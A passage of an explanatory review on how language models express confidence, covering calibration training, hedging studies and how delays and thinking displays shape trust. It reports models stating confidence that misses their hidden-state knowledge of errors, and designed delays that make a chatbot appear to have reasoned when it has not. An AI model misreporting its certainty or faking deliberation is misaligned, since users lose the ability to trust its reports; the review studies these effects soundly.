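In these tests the models rated their confidence without giving an answer, whereas Gemma had an answer to assess. But answering first didn't help Qwen. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Gemma's ratings were at least moderately informative, perhaps because Gemma is a much larger model.

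### Wording that shifts confidence

A model's confidence can also vary with the wording of its reasoning. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence mainly as the probability of the chosen option after the words "So, the answer is", which may differ from the number a model would state. Using regression, they found that "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and phrases about checking for mistakes with lower confidence.

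To test whether the phrases caused the difference, the researchers told the models to avoid five phrases that went with high confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in six of the seven models. But it also fell in five when the researchers told them to use such phrases. The instructions may have changed the reasoning more broadly, since avoiding the phrases also raised one model's accuracy from 27% to 50%. The experiment shows that instructions about wording affect confidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

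*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to statements brought the confidence of several Gemma 3 models closer to their accuracy. Adding "I'm 0% confident" had a weaker and less consistent effect, although it expresses far more doubt. The paper suggests that models may have seen such phrases less often in training.

### Probes against written forecasts

If a model's hidden states contain better information than its words, a probe that reads those states should give better confidence estimates than the model's stated ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about future events. The models read news articles, reasoned, and wrote an answer with a probability. The probes used the models' hidden states to predict whether the answer would be correct.

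| Model | AUROC, written | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, written | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained for forecasting, was overconfident when it gave high probabilities. Forecasts it put at about 93% came true 70% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence but was no better than the model at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. A user could have done about as well by reading "93%" as 70%.

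The comparison gives the probes one advantage, which is that their scale was fitted to thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the written probabilities were not adjusted in this way. In a separate mathematics test, the researchers did adjust the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

For the two GLM models, which had no special training in forecasting, the probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The advantage held for GLM-4.5-Air after the researchers removed traces that already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left too few traces to be sure it held.

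Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its consistency. As the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, agreement among its answers fell from 66% to 30%, but its average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Its accuracy barely changed from about 37%, so its stated confidence was no worse a guide to accuracy at higher temperatures. A larger version's stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning, which fits the evidence that models often settle on an answer early.

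The information a probe finds in a model's hidden states may also be available in the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a reply was better than a simple word-based classifier at predicting whether the final answer would be right. But a language model trained to read the visible text did about as well as the probe when comparing different questions. The hidden states still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.

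### How training can favour a confident tone

Developers often tune chatbots on human preferences. People choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that earn high rewards. In the usual mathematical model,

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(reward of B − reward of A))

Training can turn a slight preference for confident wording into a large increase in how often a chatbot uses it. If confident wording wins 60% of comparisons between otherwise equally good replies, its reward is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of confident wording by *e*^(0.405 ÷ β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a chatbot that had used confident wording half the time would use it 98%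 of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum.

Miao and Ungar cite early work by Tian and colleagues (2023) and Leng and colleagues (2025) as showing that such training pushes stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues tried to counter this by including stated confidence when training reward models. In the 2026 tests, newer reward models still showed a related bias, scoring blunt wrong answers above hedged ones.

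The effect of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that it made internal measures of confidence worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of confidence that models expressed in words or numbers, but stated numbers were still the worst calibrated of the measures the researchers compared.

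*MetaFaith* gives more direct evidence on preference training. Liu and colleagues found a significant link between decisiveness and confidence in only two models, neither of which had gone through preference training. The correlation was 0.40 in an early version of Tülu 3 8B and fell to −0.08 after preference training. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.65 in the base model and −0.09 in the chat version. But Qwen2.5-7B showed no significant link even as a base model, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

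Rewarding only correct answers can also cause overconfidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets a higher average reward than "I don't know", and a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model sounds sure or unsure. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though such training improves accuracy.

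### Prompts that ask for better hedges

MetaFaith, the method the study is named after, is meant to improve hedging without training. Another language model writes a system instruction, which the chatbot receives before the user's question. In the most successful version, the instruction describes the chatbot as very good at judging its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedges.

Across models and question sets, this raised the average cMFG score by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge, and accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested instructions that kept the examples of hedges but left out the description of self-awareness. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

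| Model | Simple request | Hedge examples only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

About half to four-fifths of the gain came from the examples alone. The rest may reflect better use of the model's own uncertainty, but these scores can't establish that. A model that described every answer as having an even chance of being right would also score 0.75.

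### Training on a model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It needs a set of questions but no correct answers:

1. Draw several answers to each question from the model.
2. Split each answer into claims.
3. Calculate how often the model's other answers are consistent with each claim.
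4. Add a hedge that people usually associate with that level of confidence.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The model then trains on the new answers. Suppose ten answers about the museum give 1961 seven times, 1962 twice and 1959 once. The method compares each answer with the other nine. An answer of 1961 agrees with six of them, so its confidence is 6/9, or 0.67, which becomes "likely". The confidence for 1962 is 1/9, or 0.11, which becomes "almost impossible", and for 1959 it is zero, which becomes "impossible". Because all ten answers go into the training data, the model should still give 1961 most often.

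The researchers trained OLMo 2 13B on PopQA questions and tested it on new questions from three sets.

| Questions | cMFG, told to hedge | cMFG, after training | Accuracy, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% → 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% → 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% → 65.7% |

Generating the training data took 15 hours, and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end processor. Another set of hedges worked about as well, so the gain didn't depend on the particular phrases used.

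The wording could confuse users, though. On PopQA, the trained model described 54% of its own answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". A user could read "It is almost impossible that the museum opened in 1962" as a firm denial, when 1962 would be the model's answer. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not address errors the model makes consistently.

### Rewards for confidence as well as correctness

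Another approach is to reward a model for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns only −0.01.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is

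*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

The reward also reflects how well the stated confidence serves a user who relies on an answer only if that confidence reaches a threshold *t*. The user gains 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward is exactly twice this user's average score over all possible thresholds, so it suits both cautious and less cautious users.

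Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and also tested it on six other question sets.

| | Before training | Rewarded for correctness | Rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
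| Other sets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and slightly reduced accuracy. Calibration error was still large on the other datasets, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which more than doubled the length of its replies. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the analysis.

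Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they used this combined reward on mathematics. They argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. For Qwen3-8B, this cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training and was 4.3% higher than with the combined reward.

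The exact formula may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added rewards that depend on confidence across many questions and found that, with these rewards in place, removing the squared-error term made little difference or even helped.

### Access to uncertainty or a better-fitting style

Training might help a model express uncertainty that its hidden states already contain. It might also teach the model to state lower confidence on every question, or just on questions that look difficult.

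Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' and looked for changes inside it. On factual questions, the share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. The model's predictions changed mainly at the digit that stated its confidence and hardly at all during its reasoning. The hidden states at that digit kept almost the same structure. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there.

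A uniformly cautious style could explain the fall in overconfident errors, but not all of the results. In one test, the trained model was right 35.8% of the time. If it had stated 35.8% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.358 × 0.642, or about 0.23. Its actual squared error was 0.166, so its stated confidence must have been higher, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones. The higher AUROC in Damani and colleagues' experiment is further evidence of this.

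Some of that ability could still come from recognising difficult questions. Comparing different answers to the same question helps to rule this out, because the question's difficulty stays the same. After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, OLMo 2 usually said it was "very likely" or "quite likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, but called a nonsensical alternative "almost impossible". However, the hedge came before the name, so the model may sometimes have chosen a name to fit a hedge it had already written.

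Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag doubtful steps during its reasoning, which seems to require more than a better choice of words at the end. A correct answer earned 5 points without a flag and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without a flag and nothing with one. Flagging therefore gave a higher expected score when the chance of being right was below about 57%. Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that had a flag rose from 38% to 59%. This training changed the hidden states in the later layers much more than training on a final confidence score did.

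A model trained for calibration can still have information about its errors that it doesn't express. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' method and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe on the model's hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.929. The best measure that didn't use a probe reached 0.865, and it was based on the model's token probabilities rather than its stated confidence.

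## How people read a model's hedges

Training can make a model's hedges more informative, but users benefit only if they read the hedges correctly. Hedges may just make people more wary of every answer.

Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers about museums and 80% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot starts every answer with "I think", they might accept only 50% of each. They would be misled less often but would also reject more good answers, and they would be no better at telling the two apart. If the chatbot hedged more selectively, they might accept 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A simple measure captures the difference:

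gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The gap stays at zero when the model hedges every answer and rises to 35 percentage points when it hedges selectively. Only a larger gap shows that the hedges informed readers.

### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

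In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares their estimates with the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The "matched hedges" come from a second experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
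| AUROC, people with matched hedges | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people with matched hedges | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

People who read a model's default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although its token probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right.

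In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied this wording regardless of the model's confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

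Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose hedges matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the wording already fit. For GPT-3.5, the wording fit if it was "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

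The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.694 with those cut-offs but averaged 0.649 across all the ones they tried, which is still better than with default explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently hedged this way, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on its hedges.

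Matched hedges also didn't help people when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps more when the person can look it up, as someone asking about a museum usually can.

Models also don't usually match their hedges to their confidence this well. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that weren't told to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who accepted only the unhedged answers would accept 75.3% of the wrong answers and 88.9% of the right ones.

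### Hedges in a shared puzzle

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied hedges in a puzzle game that a person and an AI play together. The person sees the target pattern and tells the AI which piece to place, but can't see the AI's 24 pieces or its board. So an instruction such as "Place the pink spiral piece" can go wrong if there are two pink spirals.

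The researchers showed 210 people recordings of earlier games up to a particular move. People rated how likely the AI was to have placed the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also chose whether to accept the move, have the AI change it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of the moves.

Each person saw one of five versions of the same moves:

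- **Generic:** the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction.
- **Described:** the original message plus a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.
- **Hedged:** the described message, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves. The researchers used the correct solutions to place these hedges and never put one on a right move.
- **Self-hedged:** the described message, plus the same hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high.
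- **Visible board:** the original message and a view of the AI's board.

For the self-hedged version, the researchers asked the model separately for a probability for each of the 24 pieces and calculated the entropy. They added a hedge when the entropy was above about 1.93 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits that an even split between four pieces would give.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
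|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 85.5 |
| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 58.5 |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 56.6 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 83.3 |

People accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often when the messages were generic. Hedged messages that also described the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78.3% to 36.4%, while people accepted nearly as many right ones. Descriptions alone cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57.1%, so about half of the drop came from letting people compare the piece with the one they had wanted.

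The self-hedged messages sounded about as unsure as the hedged ones but were much less useful. About 31% of the self-hedges were on right moves, and people accepted those moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. People accepted wrong moves with a self-hedge 41% of the time instead of 57%. They accepted wrong moves without one 62% of the time instead of 56%, possibly because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

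Overall, self-hedging lowered acceptance of right moves more than acceptance of wrong ones. This looks like a general drop in trust, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. But the gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves did not differ significantly between the described and self-hedged versions (p = 0.14), so the study doesn't establish that harm.

The study also doesn't show that hedges based on a model's uncertainty are generally unhelpful, because the model's probabilities here were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. About 69% of the self-hedges were on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done nearly as well. The study therefore compares hedges that were always correct with hedges that were almost uninformative. Many real measures of confidence fall between these two,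 and the results don't show how much people would gain from hedges based on them.

A separate test suggests one reason the model's uncertainty was a poor guide. When the researchers added similar pieces to the board, the model made many more mistakes, but its entropy barely rose. It often switched its top choice to a lookalike with almost the same confidence, so users would get no warning from a hedge based on entropy.

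People also seemed to prefer the generic messages, which helped them least. They rated the interaction's smoothness 4.08 out of 5 with generic messages, 3.29 with hedged ones and 3.00 with a visible board. Tuning a model on ratings like these might discourage useful hedges, although the human judges in the *MetaFaith* study usually preferred better-hedged answers.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can increase trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with an AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

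### A range for each phrase

Faithfulness scores usually give each hedge a single value, such as 70% for "I think". Terranova and colleagues instead asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed that its answer was right, and had them give a lowest and highest probability. The study covered 560 GPT-5 mini replies, 80 in each of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Seven to ten people rated each reply.

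The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. A single number hides this vagueness and can also hide disagreement between readers. For the reply "I guess d.", the English speakers' ranges fell into two groups that didn't overlap. If eight people read the phrase as 20% to 40% and two read it as 60% to 80%, the average of the midpoints would be 38%, which is near the top of the first group's range and far below the second group's. If a model then used the phrase to mean 38%, the second group would greatly overestimate its confidence.

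About 11% of the replies had ranges that didn't all overlap, though in English and Italian this was usually because of one person. To summarise the ranges, the researchers fitted a smooth curve called a beta distribution to each reply, choosing the curve that maximised

log(probability inside person 1's range) + log(probability inside person 2's range) + …

The curve shows which levels of confidence are most consistent with the phrase. It still blurs a split like the one over "I guess d.", because a beta distribution can't have two separate peaks between 0% and 100%.

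Italian and Hindi speakers generally read the least confident replies as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the most confident replies as less confident. These differences may be partly because GPT-5 mini wrote different phrases in each language instead of translating the same ones.

Terranova and colleagues then used the ranges to turn hedges from 23 models into confidence levels, and compared them with other measures on multiple-choice questions. From best to worst calibrated, the overall order was:

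1. The probability of the answer's token
2. Agreement among ten repeated answers
3. Hedges
4. Percentages that the model stated

The best-calibrated measure was the model's token probabilities, which most users never see. Their calibration error was 0.11 when the model only answered and 0.28 when it also had to hedge, so asking for a hedge seemed to make their calibration worse.

The order was different for questions without answer options, which the researchers tested on a few medium-sized models. Hedges had a calibration error of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for token probabilities, which in longer answers partly reflect how predictable the wording is. Both errors are too large for either measure to be a safe guide to accuracy.

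### Relying on an answer in another language

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether this varies by language. They recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions in both of their languages with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later.

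The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used very confident wording. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
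| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different kinds of question. GPT-4o expressed its confidence as instructed in only 29% of its English replies but 89% of its French ones, so the differences in its error rate may partly reflect which replies the researchers could count. Because people saw only the opening words, the study measures how much they trust the wording and can't test whether they would recognise a wrong answer.

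GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people relied more on the Japanese replies whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. The extra hedging may therefore not make the model safer for Japanese speakers, because a translated hedge can be a weaker warning than the original.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that Japanese speakers read very confident replies as less confident than speakers of other languages did. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI sounded, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use its answer. These judgements can differ, as in the puzzle study, where descriptions made people more doubtful of the AI's moves without making the AI sound less confident.

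### Learning from experience

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they find out when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe how a person interprets an AI's stated confidence with

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The baseline trust, *b*, affects how much the person trusts every answer, while the sensitivity, *w*, determines how much their trust depends on the stated confidence. On average, people began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Someone with these values would expect the AI to be right about 89% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, and 29% when it stated 10%. If *b* fell by 1, they would trust both answers less, at 75% and 13%, but still rank them in the same order.

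In the experiment, 200 people judged whether a simulated AI had correctly said which colour of dot was most common. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, people learned whether they had judged correctly. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They had learned to discount the AI's high confidence without ignoring it. When higher confidence instead meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people still hadn't learned the pattern by the later rounds.

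The conditions were unusually good for learning, because feedback was immediate and the confidence scores were informative enough for an ideal judge to be right 97% of the time. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. They also see confidence expressed in words more often than in numbers, and what they learn about a word such as "probably" in one subject may not carry over to another.

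## How people read a pause or a display of thinking

A chatbot's hedges come from the model, but the wait before an answer also depends on the servers and the interface, and a different model may have written the text in the "thinking" panel. People still draw conclusions from both the wait and the panel. Researchers have tested this by adding waits and thinking displays unrelated to how the chatbot produced its reply.

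### What happens during a wait

The time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the reply. Roughly,

time to first token = queueing and travel + reading the prompt + (hidden tokens ÷ tokens per second) + tool calls + deliberate delay

A request first crosses the network and may queue for a free processor. The model then runs the prompt through its layers, which takes longer if the user has attached a long document. A reasoning model then writes its trace, which the user may never see. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per reply. If the model searches the web, it also waits for the results. Finally, the interface can hold back text that is ready. Once the first token appears, the remaining time is the length of the rest of the answer divided by the writing speed.

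Suppose two people ask the same chatbot about a museum and each wait nine seconds. The chatbot writes 100 tokens per second for both.

| Part of the wait | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing and travel | 0.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Reading the prompt | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Hidden reasoning | 8.0 s (800 tokens) | 1.0 s (100 tokens) |
| Total | 9.0 s | 9.0 s |

The model wrote eight times as much hidden reasoning for the first person, but neither of them could tell from the wait.

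Even engineers can find these parts of a delay hard to separate. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes testing OpenAI's new voice system on real traffic. One supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected, so requests piled up and delays grew. Sending a conversation to a distant data centre added more delay. Some of the team's measurements had mixed different sources of delay, so the team had to add more detailed ones.

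The amount of hidden reasoning also depends on settings. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* describes four thinking levels, from Light to Heavy. Only Pro subscribers can choose the lowest and highest. ChatGPT keeps the chosen level for later chats, so a long wait may partly reflect a choice the user made weeks ago. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the setting is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". The models are trained to adjust how much they write based on that line.

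Developers can change the visible wait without changing the reasoning much. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude's answer starts to appear sooner if the application doesn't request a summary of the reasoning, but the customer pays for the same number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI suggests asking the model to write a short preamble before it reasons further, so that users see something earlier, but the preamble can't reflect the result of that later reasoning.

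### Predictable text can arrive faster

The writing speed can also vary within a single answer. One cause is speculative decoding, a technique that uses a small, fast model to help a large one:

1. The small model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all the guesses in one run. It can do this because the guessed tokens are already there to read, like the tokens of a prompt.
3. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with a token of its own. If it accepts them all, it adds one more.

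With the standard rule for accepting guesses, the final text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Only the timing changes. If the small model makes *k* guesses and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, the average number of tokens per round is

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With four guesses, this gives 4.1 tokens per round when *a* is 0.9 and 1.9 when *a* is 0.5. At 25 rounds per second, the text would arrive at about 102 tokens per second in the first case and 48 in the second.

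Stock phrases and names that have already appeared are easy to guess, so they tend to arrive quickly, while an unusual name arrives more slowly. Timing can therefore carry some information about what the model is writing, but it reflects how predictable the words are to a small model. That is a poor guide to whether they are true, since a popular misconception may be very easy to guess. Interfaces can also remove this information by evening out the pace before the text reaches the screen.

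### The same model after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Researchers can study how people interpret a wait by controlling its length. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which they presented at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. Their participants were 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least monthly.

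Each person completed three tasks with the help of GPT-4o. Half the groups did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as replying to a friend considering a career change. The researchers' software held back every reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, then released the text at 25 tokens per second. Each person had the same wait throughout. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no mention of thinking.

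People rated GPT-4o's responses as more thoughtful after longer waits. GPT-4o writes no hidden reasoning trace, so the extra seconds didn't give it more time to reason.

| Wait | Thoughtfulness (out of 7) | People who noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 26.6% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66.3% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 81.5% |

The difference between 2 and 9 seconds is real but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Usefulness ratings also rose, from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. Trust, clarity, relevance, and how well the responses met people's expectations didn't change significantly. People sent about as many prompts whether they waited 2 seconds or 20.

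Tan and colleagues suggest that a wait of about 9 seconds may be a "sweet spot", but their results give little support for this, because neither thoughtfulness nor usefulness differed significantly between 9 and 20 seconds. They also tested seven ratings of quality, and a standard correction for multiple tests would make the effect on usefulness non-significant and leave the effect on thoughtfulness borderline.

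Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference to them. About 31% (43 people, or 18% of everyone in the study) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and this was more common after longer waits. Another 14% wondered about a technical problem. The 31% figure is approximate because the two people who sorted the comments agreed only moderately on some of the categories.

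### When effort stands in for quality

Tan and colleagues relate the higher thoughtfulness ratings to the effort heuristic, people's tendency to judge something as better if more effort seems to have gone into it. To apply this to a chatbot, people have to infer both that a longer wait means more effort and that more effort means a better answer.

Time in a queue lengthens the wait without adding any effort. It is also doubtful that more effort means a better answer, because a model's longer attempts at a question are often less accurate than its shorter ones. Someone who relied on the heuristic could therefore trust an answer more when the model had difficulty producing it.

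People don't always rate a machine's output more highly when it seems to have taken effort. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes research by Efendić and colleagues (2020), who found that people took slowness as a sign of effort in algorithms as well as in people. But participants thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so the apparent effort didn't make its predictions seem better. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work with the opposite result, in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate or trustworthy. They also describe a study of image generators in which users thought longer waits meant the AI was "thinking harder" and sometimes rated identical images more highly after a longer wait.

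The CHI results fall between these findings, since the wait made responses seem more thoughtful but didn't make people trust them more. The type of task may matter. People might expect good career advice to take thought, but a delay before a simple fact could look like a fault. The experiment didn't include questions like the museum question, so it can't show whether a nine-second pause would make "1961" more or less convincing.

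### Delays added on purpose

Tan and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that developers could deliberately slow some replies. They cite studies in which delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and made them rely less on AI. In their own experiment, though, only five people mentioned using the wait productively, for example to plan their next question.

The objection to deliberate delays is that users can't check how long the computer needed, so a delay can make a chatbot seem to have reasoned when it hasn't. Tan and colleagues cite work by Shi that classes such cues as a deceptive design called "performative deliberation". This differs from performative reasoning because it is a designer's choice about timing or display and needs no reasoning text.

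A pause can be useful without misleading the user. Tan and colleagues suggest using it to ask the user a question, such as what they expect the answer to include. If the pause is meant to make the user think, designers can explain that in the interface and let the user skip the wait.

### Thinking text that played no part in the answer

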